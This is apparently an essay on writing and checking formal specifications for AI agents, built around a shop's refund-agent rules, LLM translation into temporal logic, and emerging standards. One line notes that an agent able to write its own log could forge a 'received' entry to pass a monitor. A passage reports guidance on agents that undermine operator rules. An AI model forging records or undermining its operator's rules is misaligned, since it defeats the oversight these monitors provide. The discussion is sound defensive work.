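R2 starts as a manager's wish not to pay for goods that never come back, and not to send money the customer hasn't agreed to. The manager turns this into a sentence: no refund before the shop has received the return and the customer has confirmed. Some of the intention is already missing, since the sentence makes no exception for a parcel that the courier lost. A developer then decides which events count as "received" and "confirmed", writes a formula over those events, and connects the names in the formula to entries in the log. Suppose the result is

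$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{refund\_issued} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{received} \wedge \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{confirmed}\bigr)$$

The full version of R2 also needs order numbers and amounts, but the worst fault here is that the formula uses an outdated event name. The payment service used to log `refund_issued`, but since its last update it logs `issue_refund`. The old name is still on the list of known events, so no tool reports an error. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, and here the left side is false at every position of every trace. The formula therefore holds, and the shop's dashboard would show perfect compliance, even if the agent's first action is to refund $127 for a tablet that the customer still has.

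Chechik, Kang and colleagues, in *Specification Engineering*, report on a week of discussions in September 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They observe that much research takes specifications as input, but much less examines where specifications come from. Researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to check it against a person's intent. The participants disagreed about what a specification is. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, and others would apply it to nearly any software artefact, including code.

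### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

A formula holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the verdict. To find such parts, a program replaces one of them with something harder to satisfy and checks the formula again. In the faulty R2, it can replace everything to the right of the arrow with "false":

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{refund\_issued} \rightarrow \mathit{false})$$

This is true exactly when no `refund_issued` event ever occurs. If it holds on every trace in the log, the conditions about the return and the confirmation have never affected a verdict, and the developer should find out why.

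Such faults are common in hardware design, where engineers have used this check since the 1990s. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of formulas typically held trivially in the first verification runs of a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its assumed environment. In agent logs, a rule can hold vacuously without being faulty, as a rule about refunds above $200 does in any week without a large refund. The rule's author can check by asking for a witness, which is a trace in which such a refund occurs and the rule holds because its conditions are true.

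Checks that look only at the formula would miss the fault in R2. The formula is satisfiable, since some trace makes it true, and it isn't a tautology, since a trace with a `refund_issued` event could make it false. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which presents a system for translating prose into LTL, reports that 86.2% of the system's outputs were syntactically correct, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. At least 58% therefore passed all three checks and were still wrong.

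A consistency check determines whether a set of rules allows any acceptable behaviour. Suppose another team at the shop adds the rule that a customer may confirm only after a refund. Both this rule and R2 use the event `confirmed`, but in the new rule it stands for confirming that the money has arrived, and in R2 for agreeing to the refund beforehand. The first refund then needs an earlier confirmation, which itself needs an earlier refund, so the agent can never refund anyone.

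A solver that looks for any trace satisfying both rules will still find the one in which nothing happens. Prohibitions are nearly always consistent in this weak sense. The specification writer has to add what must remain possible, here **F** *refund*, and the solver then reports that no trace satisfies everything. A short list of outcomes that the rules must permit takes little effort to write and catches a surprising number of mistakes.

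### Example traces and altered rules

A manager who can't read temporal logic can still judge a short story about one customer. A tool can exploit this by showing traces on which different readings of a rule disagree. For R2, two readings are plausible. Either the return and the confirmation may come in any order, or the customer has to confirm after the return has arrived:

| Trace | Any order | Confirmation after arrival | Faulty formula |
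|---|---|---|---|
| A: received, confirmed, refund | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B: confirmed, received, refund | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| C: received, refund | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

If the manager rejects trace C, that rules out the faulty formula. To judge trace B, the manager must decide whether a customer can confirm before posting the parcel, which the original sentence left unclear.

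Asking people to accept or reject traces works only if they understand the traces. Chechik and colleagues summarize a large study in which students wrote specifications in Alloy and received various hints, including diagrams of counterexamples. None of the hints affected what the students retained, and only exact error locations improved their immediate performance. The result doesn't apply directly here, because the students had to repair a formula, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a trace. It is still a reason to test whether real managers understand the traces before relying on their answers.

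The examples themselves need checking, and mutation does this. A program makes small changes to the rule and checks whether the examples distinguish each altered rule from the original. With the "any order" reading and traces A to C, changing "and" to "or" makes the rule accept trace C, so the examples expose the change. They also expose the deletion of the condition about confirmation. But if the program deletes the condition about the return, the altered rule gives the same three verdicts as the original, because no example tests whether the return matters. Adding a fourth trace, "confirmed, refund", exposes this change, because the original rule rejects it and the altered rule accepts it.

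None of these changes to the right-hand side of the faulty formula alters any verdict, so mutation finds that fault too. The vacuity check is in effect one severe mutation. Some altered rules mean the same as the original, so no trace can tell them apart, and a person has to review any altered rule that gives the same verdicts as the original.

### Two implementers

Another test is to have two developers each write a monitor independently from the same text, then run both monitors on the same traces. If one developer allows the confirmation before the return and the other doesn't, their monitors will give different results on trace B. Unlike with hand-picked examples, nobody has to think of trace B beforehand, because a program can generate thousands of traces and report the ones where the results differ.

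Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, recommends this test for prose specifications, with two engineers or two independent language models as the implementers. The idea comes from N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s in which several teams write the same program so that their errors don't coincide. Monperrus offers the test as a heuristic and doesn't measure how many ambiguities it finds. In the paper's experiment, Claude Code instead implemented a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then implemented the same specification again. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied it. This shows that a short specification can be enough, but the two programs were hardly independent, since the first produced the second.

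Agreement between implementers is weaker evidence about a specification than disagreement, because implementers can make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models with similar training will probably share even more habits. For example, both might interpret "received" as a status field without considering whether anyone opened the box.

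### The review and its headline figure

Writing formulas takes expertise that most organizations lack, so many researchers hope that language models will do it. But Dantas and colleagues report in their review that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning.

The review followed PRISMA 2020, a standard for systematic reviews. A search of six databases in late May 2026 found 71 distinct records. One reviewer excluded 24 by title and abstract and 9 more after reading the full text, leaving 38 studies. In September, three of its authors repeated the search to test the screening. They agreed well on which records belonged (kappa 0.81), but the new search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed, although they were available in May. The sample is therefore patchy.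 The review reports these problems and rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as Very Low.

Both percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which isn't one of the 38 studies and which the review cites through another survey. *Planetarium* reports 24.8% for GPT-4o, which received no examples, and 34.2% for Google's Gemma 2 27B after extra training for the task. The figures are therefore results for two models from 2024 on one test, not a range that summarises the 38 studies.

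A task in PDDL has two files. The domain file defines the possible actions and the predicates, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner, a conventional search program, looks for actions that lead from the initial state to the goal. In the Planetarium benchmark, a model receives the domain file and an English description of the problem and has to write the problem file. The benchmark has 145,918 such descriptions in three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

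Files with different text can describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues compare them as graphs of objects and facts. Their program adds to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. For instance, if there are only two blocks and the goal is to have block 1 on block 2, then block 2 must be on the table, even if the file omits that fact. The program then checks whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs identical.

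Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the task in the text. A user who ran the planner on these files would almost always get a plan, but it would usually solve a different task from the one in the text.

But many of these errors don't show that the models misunderstood the English. The models kept declaring types for objects, as many PDDL files do, although the domain files for the blocks and the balls don't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. It is much the same mistake as `refund_issued`, a name that would be correct in some other system. It still matters to a program that has to use the file, but it is far easier to fix than a misread goal.

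### Newer results

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on problems from Planetarium and let it revise its answers after automatic feedback. The model scored 26.7% without an example in the prompt and 41.7% with one. On AutoPlanBench, whose descriptions come from templates that follow the reference file closely, it scored 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one.

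They also tried problems with durations and numerical quantities, which matter for rules about deadlines and amounts. With an example in the prompt, 73.3% of the files passed every automatic check and a review by a second model acting as a critic, but only 6.7% matched the reference. The comparison is strict, so some of the mismatches may be acceptable. The critic's verdicts are not a reliable guide to which ones, because they agreed with human judgement in only 13 of 24 cases, which is close to chance. Rosa and colleagues describe the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

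Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) report a much better result in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that employees of their planning company had written in everyday language, and the models translated 92% to 96% of them correctly. The task was easier than in Planetarium because the models received the domain and the list of objects and wrote only the goal.

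Half of the goals, 45 in all, were impossible to express in the given domain, so the models should have declined them. Each model still wrote formulas for two to four of them. With an earlier version of the prompt, which had no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, the models wrote many more such formulas. This error is nasty for a shop, because a manager who asks for a rule that the vocabulary can't express gets a formula anyway.

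PDDL describes tasks, whereas R2 restricts how a task may proceed, so results for temporal logic are closer to what the shop needs. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small open models and tried to help them by enforcing the grammar of LTL and retrieving relevant examples. Here are its results for one model next to the other studies that report both syntax and meaning:

| Study | Language | Model or system | Valid syntax | Right meaning |
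|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | The paper's own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTL | Mistral-Nemo-12B alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTL | Mistral-Nemo-12B with both aids | 92.8% | 67.1% |

The rows use different tests, so the systems can't be ranked against each other. Within each row, scores for correct meaning are well below scores for correct syntax. The models tested are old or small. Current ones would probably do better, but these studies can't show by how much.

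Translations from natural language into formal specifications are hard to score. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) points out that logical equivalence makes little sense as a criterion when the names in a formula come from the request and not from a fixed system. One translator may write `refund` and another `payment_returned`, and logic alone can't determine whether they mean the same event. The paper instead uses a language model as judge, which can make mistakes.

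### Typical mistranslations

Some mistakes recur across models. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models often reversed the arrow in a requirement that allowed a manual override except under certain conditions. Reversing the arrow in R2 gives

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathbf{O}\,\mathit{received} \wedge \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{confirmed} \rightarrow \mathit{refund}\bigr)$$

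This specification permits any refund before the parcel arrives. Once both conditions are true, it requires every event to be a refund. Almost any example trace would reveal the mistake.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, reports that GPT-4o left out "eventually" when formalising a requirement that a navigation system in a certain mode will eventually produce one of four outputs. The resulting formula required the output immediately. The same mistake in R7 would require the agent to settle or escalate a claim at the moment the claim becomes valid. The paper calls such errors "silent failures" because the formula is well formed and the user gets no warning.

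These tests mostly leave out the hardest part of the job, which is deciding which predicates exist and what each action changes. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium spares the model these decisions by supplying the domain. For the refund agent, they include what counts as receiving a parcel. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented an experiment on this earlier stage at Dagstuhl. People and AI agents each started with the same loose brief for adaptable search-and-rescue drones and developed increasingly formal designs. The agents wrote well-formed documents but fixed details too early and let the meanings of terms change. He calls these documents "specifictions". The results are preliminary, and the summary gives no error rates.

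### Whether the important rules can be specified at all

Even a perfect translation into a formal language needs a coherent source. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal methods work for clients, argues that most systems have no precise and coherent specification, even an unwritten one. Instead they have too many partial specifications, in slides, manuals, tests and people's heads, and these contradict each other. When the company reports that a system departs from its documents, clients often reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago.

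The essay's main example is the PDF file format, which proved hard to specify despite having a well-maintained standard and a huge number of implementations. Users blame the software when a document won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for a US defence research programme, and the result matched neither what PDF readers do nor what anyone agreed they should do.

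The essay draws on one company's experience and gives no counts, but its PDF case is hard to dismiss. The case shows that even a widely used and documented system may have no complete specification. It doesn't rule out partial rules, and the essay accepts that most systems follow some formal specification in their core. The essay names compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels as naturally suited to formal treatment, partly because they have a clear boundary and people agree on what should happen at that boundary.

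R1 is in the same position, since it limits a number at the payment service and nobody disputes what the number means. "The agent handled the complaint well" is more like PDF. An agent may even make this worse, as PDF readers do, because the more customer mistakes it works around, the less clear it becomes what counts as a valid claim.

The essay also suggests a limit to the example traces. When clients are asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often answer that they have never thought about it. The manager who accepts trace B may likewise be deciding the rule only then. That is acceptable, since someone has to decide it, but the check then can't confirm an earlier intention, because there wasn't one.

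Another dispute concerns rules meant to govern effects on the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to give an AI system three things: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish only a bound on the probability of harm.

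For the shop, the specification could be "we pay only for goods that we have got back". The world model could state that the warehouse wrongly records an arrival for at most one refund request in 1,000. If a gate allows payment only when the record shows an arrival, the chance of paying for missing goods is at most 0.1% per request. The original R2 relies on the warehouse just as much but does not state this assumption. With an explicit model, someone can measure the warehouse's error rate and check the assumption. Any claim about effects in the world depends on assumptions about the world, and the best argument for this approach is that it shows people which assumptions they need to test.

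Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what will happen. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly argues that the three-part proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model is close enough to reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing things that could go wrong and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen. He develops a widely used software testing tool and likes formal verification as one method among several.

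His most striking example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for synthesising DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the DNA in the human body does, so nobody could write the world model such a proof needs. The shop has a small version of this problem. If customers learn to post a brick in a tablet's box, the warehouse will scan it as an arrival and the shop will pay for it, even though the proof is still valid. An error rate measured on honest customers would no longer apply.

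The objection shows that a proof can't be more reliable than its model of the world, but not that leaving that model implicit is better. Threat modelling rests on beliefs about the world too. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for current tools to verify. This is a strong argument against trying to prove things about the language model itself, but it doesn't affect proofs about the software around it, such as the PocketFlow proof, which assumes nothing about the weights.

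Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems so that the important properties are provable, instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. Those properties can be fairly coarse, such as that a chip never reveals its cryptographic keys, or that a trusted component accepts a design from an untrusted AI only with a proof that the design meets stated limits. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the trusted component can be simple. A coarse rule for the DNA machine might permit only sequences on an approved list, which a program can check without predicting what any sequence does in a body.

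R1 is a rule of this type. The payment service can hold each customer to $500 a day without modelling parcels, couriers or bricks, and the cap limits the loss even if everything the shop believes about the return is false. Omohundro's argument therefore shows that some valuable guarantees need only an accurate description of the boundary.

Such guarantees may cover only part of the danger. A $500 refund for a brick complies with R1, and somebody still has to decide which DNA sequences belong on the list, which requires the biological knowledge that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Harm can also occur beyond the boundary. A routine email from the agent could trigger a fault in the courier's software even if the agent stayed within every limit the shop set, and nobody could write a rule against this without knowing about the fault.

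## What would make a specification language a standard

Agent frameworks record events at different moments, so even a formula that the shop has checked carefully can change meaning when the shop moves it to another framework.

### The same rule in two frameworks

Suppose the shop's current framework logs a refund when the agent requests it. A new framework logs it when the payment service commits the refund, which means that the money leaves and nobody can cancel the request any more. The shop copies R2 across without changing a character. Here are two runs on order 4821, with a payment service that takes half an hour to commit:

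| Time | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The customer confirms $127 | The customer confirms $127 |
| 09:00 | | The return arrives |
| 09:10 | The agent requests the refund | The agent requests the refund |
| 09:25 | The return arrives | The warehouse finds the wrong tablet and reopens the return |
| 09:40 | The payment service commits | The payment service commits |
| **R2 in the old framework** | Broken | Satisfied |
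| **R2 in the new framework** | Satisfied | Broken |

Both monitors evaluate the formula correctly. Neither framework is stricter than the other, so the shop can't choose one as the safer option. The move also affects enforcement, because a gate can't block a refund if the new framework reports it only after the payment service has committed it.

The shop can repair R2 by using two event names, `refund_requested` and `refund_committed`, and deciding which one the rule restricts. It should restrict the commitment if it wants to avoid losing money, or the request if it wants to know whether the agent acted properly. It can also restrict both, with a gate that checks the request and a payment service that checks again before committing the refund.

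### What two systems have to share

Let *r* be what actually happens in a run, ρ(*r*) the trace that a framework records, and *V* the verdict of its monitor. A rule is portable between frameworks A and B if

$$V_A(\rho_A(r)) = V_B(\rho_B(r)) \quad\text{for every run } r$$

Two kinds of conformance test follow from this. The first gives both monitors the same recorded trace and compares their verdicts. R2 passes this test because the two monitors agree on every trace. The second gives both frameworks the same scripted sequence of tool calls and compares the traces they record. The script should replace the language model, since a model might make different calls each time. A test payment service that delays, fails or answers twice would expose the difference in R2. If a standard included only the first kind of test, both of the shop's frameworks would pass, even though the verdict on R2 could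 still change from one framework to the other.

To pass both, the systems need more than a common formula. In an invented notation, the declarations that accompany R2 might be:

```
refund(order, amount)
  recorded: when the payment service commits
  source:   payment_service; the agent cannot write to it
received(order)
  recorded: when warehouse staff have opened the parcel
  source:   warehouse_db; entries up to 5 minutes late
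confirmed(order, amount)
  recorded: when a judge reads a message as a confirmation
  required: wrong "yes" on at most 0.1% of other messages
rules:      refunds, version 2.1
```

The "recorded" lines define the event vocabulary. The "source" lines matter because if a framework let the agent write its own log, the agent could get any refund accepted by first adding a false `received` entry.

A formal semantics has to specify what happens in cases that a formula leaves open. If the warehouse database doesn't respond, LeanGuard refuses the refund, while a Datalog rule treats the missing fact as false. If a session ends with a claim still open, one monitor may report that the agent broke R7 and another that the claim is pending. The semantics also has to specify how to order events from different sources, because two clocks that differ by a second can reverse the order of a return and a refund.

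A standard can only require judges to meet an error rate, because two judges will never agree on every message. It has to set a separate rate for each predicate and each direction of error. If errors are independent, cutting the rate of false confirmations from 2% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one across 20 ordinary messages from 33% to about 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 messages that resemble the shop's own and produce no false confirmations.

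An agent may also be subject to several specifications that conflict. Suppose the shop's rules allow a $350 refund with a manager's approval, but the payment provider's rules forbid refunds above $300 to new cards. XACML, an older access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, names ways to combine such conflicting results. The refund is refused under "deny overrides" but allowed under "first applicable" if the shop's rules are listed first. Each specification file therefore has to declare which method to use.

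Version numbers matter when a claim is still open as the version changes. If the shop adds an exception for lost parcels in November, a refund for a parcel lost in October breaks the old R2 and satisfies the new one. The trace therefore has to record which version was in force, and the new version has to state whether it covers open claims.

### FIPA's agent communication language

Researchers have tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages before. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) discusses KQML, a language from the early 1990s in which each message had a type such as "ask" or "tell". It describes KQML's successor, the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), as the first organised effort to standardise communication in the broader agent community. Messages in FIPA's language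 had a fixed structure, with fields for the sender, the receiver and the content.

FIPA also gave each type of message a formal meaning. Before agent *i* may inform agent *j* of φ, this must be true:

$$B_i\,\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)$$

The sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a firm (*Bif*) or tentative (*Uif*) view on φ. An agent that writes "Your order has shipped" conforms only if it believes that the order has shipped and does not believe that the customer already has a view on whether it has.

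In 1998 Michael Wooldridge argued that a standard needs a verifiable semantics, so that an outsider can check whether an agent conforms. Nobody could do this for FIPA's language, because there was no general method for deciding what an arbitrary program believes. Munindar Singh objected in the same year that a standard should define messages by their public effects. In his alternative, an agent that informs another commits itself to the truth of what it said, and anyone with the record can later hold it to that commitment. The belief and evidence versions of R6 differ in the same way.

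Developers used FIPA's message format but ignored its rules about what senders must believe. JADE, a popular platform for such agents, delivered messages in the standard format without checking their senders' beliefs. The semantics probably wasn't the only reason the language declined, since few companies had agents that needed to talk to other companies' agents, and web services gave them a simpler way to connect programs. But the objection is stronger for language models, because their beliefs are harder to locate than those of the programs FIPA designed the language for.

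### The Property Specification Language

The hardware industry did better with a standard for temporal logic. In the 1990s several chip companies had their own languages for stating what a circuit must do. In 2002 the industry group Accellera chose IBM's language, Sugar, over proposals from Intel, Motorola and Verisity. It became the Property Specification Language, or PSL, and the IEEE adopted it in 2005 as standard 1850. A typical rule is

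```
assert always (req -> eventually! ack) @(posedge clk);
```

Every request on the wire `req` must eventually get an acknowledgement on `ack`. The last part of the rule is a recording point, which means every tool reads the signals when the clock signal rises and ignores a short flicker between two readings. If a simulation stops after a request and before the acknowledgement, PSL defines the rule as "pending", not "failed". R7 needs the same distinction when a conversation ends.

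The major vendors of design software supported PSL, and the 2008 version of the hardware language VHDL included it. Engineers had a good reason to write a rule in PSL, because they could use it in both simulation and formal proofs. PSL still lost most of the market to SystemVerilog Assertions, a similar notation that the IEEE also standardised in 2005. Surveys by the Wilson Research Group have repeatedly found SystemVerilog Assertions far ahead, most likely because they were part of a language that many engineers already used to design and test circuits, so there was no separate notation to learn.

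Much of the work on PSL survived anyway, because the two committees aligned the meanings of their temporal operators. For agents, this suggests that agreement on semantics matters more than agreement on notation, and that rules should be built into tools developers already use.

Hardware is an easier case, however. The parts of a circuit share a clock, and its designers can observe every signal in a simulation. An agent's events come from a shop, a bank and a courier, which have different owners and no common clock. The chip companies had also used their own languages for years before agreeing on one, whereas the languages for agents are recent and most have no users besides their developers.

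### Protocols for connecting agents

Most current standards work concerns how agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) carries requests from an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. Sander and colleagues classified nine such protocols by who or what the agent communicates with, what a message contains, whether the protocol tracks the interaction, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message format is. None of these dimensions describes acceptable behaviour, and the paper lists policy enforcement among the open gaps. MCP lets a tool's provider mark the tool as read-only or destructive, which comes close to a statement about behaviour. But these marks are only hints, and under the protocol, developers should not trust them when they come from an untrusted server.

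The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. Its draft minutes (IETF, 2026) describe a July meeting about a possible working group on agent communication. In non-binding polls, participants favoured forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The draft charter put the "behavioral security" of agents out of scope. One participant objected that the protocol should at least carry audit signals, so that applications could detect misuse. One of the proposal's presenters expected the work on OAuth, the existing standard for delegated access, to supply rules about what an agent may do. An OAuth token can allow an agent to issue refunds up to a set amount, but it cannot require that the item be returned first.

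The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), another proposed charter, covers how a program finds an agent and learns its type. The IETF's November agenda is more relevant to specifications because it includes a session on auditing and how it differs from logging. A standard audit record could supply traces for monitors, but that session was only to discuss whether to start work.

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. One IETF group she describes lets publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, which is a rule about behaviour, but the group doesn't attempt to enforce these preferences or determine whether a system respected them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a community group on protocols for agents to find, identify and work with each other. The W3C also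 has a 2018 standard, the Open Digital Rights Language, which can express permissions, prohibitions, duties, and consequences for unfulfilled duties. This standard is closer to what R3 requires than anything in the agent protocols, but the W3C designed it mainly for licensing digital content, and a formal semantics was still a separate project after the standard appeared.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can use it to check whether the shop has a process for reviewing its refund agent, but the standard provides no notation for R2.

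### Logs and identity

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes naming conventions for software logs, including those of agents. It records an agent's tool call as a "span", which has a name, a start time and an end time, and optionally the arguments and the result. A monitor could read these records from different frameworks without a new converter for each. R2 would remain ambiguous, because the span for `issue_refund` starts when the software makes the call and ends when the call returns, but a payment service that replies "accepted" may commit the money half an hour later. The conventions therefore standardise the format of the records but cover only part of what a recording point requires.

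Identity gets more attention. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and includes research on security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), written for NIST and published in October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. A specification language needs all of this to check R3, but they don't define a language for the rules. NIST acknowledges that current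 standards and technology don't fully meet the principles.

Companies are also defining identity protocols. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a planned protocol for personal agents that deal with businesses. A customer could give an agent read-only or write access and send it to ask a shop about a return. Limits on specific actions may come later. Until then, customers can't use the protocol to let an agent change a delivery date but forbid it from accepting a voucher instead of money.

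Two efforts do concern behaviour. IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has started a group on agents' trustworthiness as well as their identity. The group plans to produce common terminology and benchmarks for continuous assessment, among other outputs, and scheduled its first meeting for November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes US guidance for developers whose agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction in ways that undermine the operator's rules. The guidance covers how to detect, stop and report such actions. Neither effort provides a checkable notation for the rules, so each developer must still decide what counts as breaking one.

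### ARIA's shared languages

The most ambitious work on a common language comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme builds on the proposal to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together should produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. A certificate is an argument that a program can easily check, showing that a controller meets its specification in a given world model.

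In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, programme director Ammann explains why ARIA doesn't pick one existing language. Engineers use differential equations for some systems and networks of discrete states for others, and choosing one notation would limit what the programme could cover. ARIA therefore wants a common foundation in which authors can define specialised languages and combine them. Specifications could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For the shop, a specification might let the agent raise a customer's chance of losing money by at most 0.1 percentage points.

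The planned software would store specifications as structured objects rather than text, which could help with managing versions. A tool that merges text would accept both R2 and the rule that a customer may confirm only after a refund. ARIA's design would merge the meanings of the two rules and report which constraint the combination violates, if the specification also required that refunds remain possible.

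Ammann also raises the problem of moving a proof from one organisation to another. The recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns their own system. In the shop's case, a vendor might prove that its gate enforces R2 for requested refunds, and the shop might install the gate where the log contains committed refunds. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the shop's system. To prevent this, a certificate would have to include the recording points.

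ARIA's languages are much broader than a refund agent needs, since they must also describe power grids and medical devices. The plan does not define a vocabulary for agents' tool calls, so someone else would have to add one. It is also only a plan, for a programme that ends in late 2027. ARIA has already moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and given up on early international agreement about its original way of checking AI systems. The plan lists the maintenance, standards and governance of its open-source tools as open questions.

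### A small core or one complete language

A complete language would let the shop write all seven rules in one place. It would also define how they combine, for example when a rule about delegated authority depends on a judge's reading of a message. But few tools could implement all of it, because R4 requires extra runs, R5 a calibrated judge and R7 a timer outside the agent. A language with all of these would also lose the automatic checks that Ray's restricted language makes possible.

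The alternative is a small core with optional extensions. The core could contain events with recording points, sources, past operators, simple counters, a verdict for undecided cases, and versions. R1 and R2 would mostly fit in it, but R2 would need an extension if a judge decides what counts as a confirmation. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (2025) similarly proposes that agent protocols carefully add a few shared building blocks to the existing web. A participant at the IETF meeting also asked for the minimum set of primitives that would make the new work useful.

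Extensions are risky if tools silently ignore the ones they don't support. If a tool can't compare runs and skips R4 without warning, the shop will see a report with no violations. The certificates that secure websites address this problem by allowing an extension to be marked as critical. Software that doesn't recognise a critical extension has to reject the certificate. A tool for agents should likewise refuse a specification with a required extension it can't handle.

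ARIA compares its ambition to the relational model of databases and to SQL, the language that grew around it. SQL's history supports the smaller design. Since 1999 its standard has had a mandatory core and a long list of optional features. Vendors still have their own dialects, and developers often must rewrite queries when they change products, but the shared core has been enough to make the language and the skills portable. A core also seems the better choice for agents, provided the extensions use the same definitions of events and verdicts. Otherwise a rule that combines two extensions would have no agreed meaning.

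### Whether it is too early

Some experts at the IETF meeting would rather wait before standardising. One suggested that what others call fragmentation may just be early experimentation. Another worried that nobody had shown how to pass complicated authorisation data between agents safely, and wanted the group to wait for a proof of concept. Participants also wanted "AI agent" defined first. MCP is still changing, too. According to the discussion, its next version removes sessions, so a rule that applies "for the rest of the session" would need something else to define where a session ends.

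Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ryan Galluzzo of NIST as saying that standards are normally much more mature when the institute starts this kind of work. He adds that most respondents to NIST prefer to extend existing standards. FIPA's experience supports caution, since it standardised a semantics before anyone could test conformance to it.

These are good reasons not to fix the operators or the notation now, but weaker reasons to delay the event vocabulary and the tests. A published collection of traces with agreed verdicts, including the two runs on order 4821, would be easy to produce and correct. Developers of different languages could test against it without giving up their own designs, and disagreements would show which definitions the standard still needs. Waiting also risks permanent gaps in logs. If a framework never recorded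 when the payment service committed a refund, no later standard can recover that time, and nobody will be able to say whether the refund came before the return.
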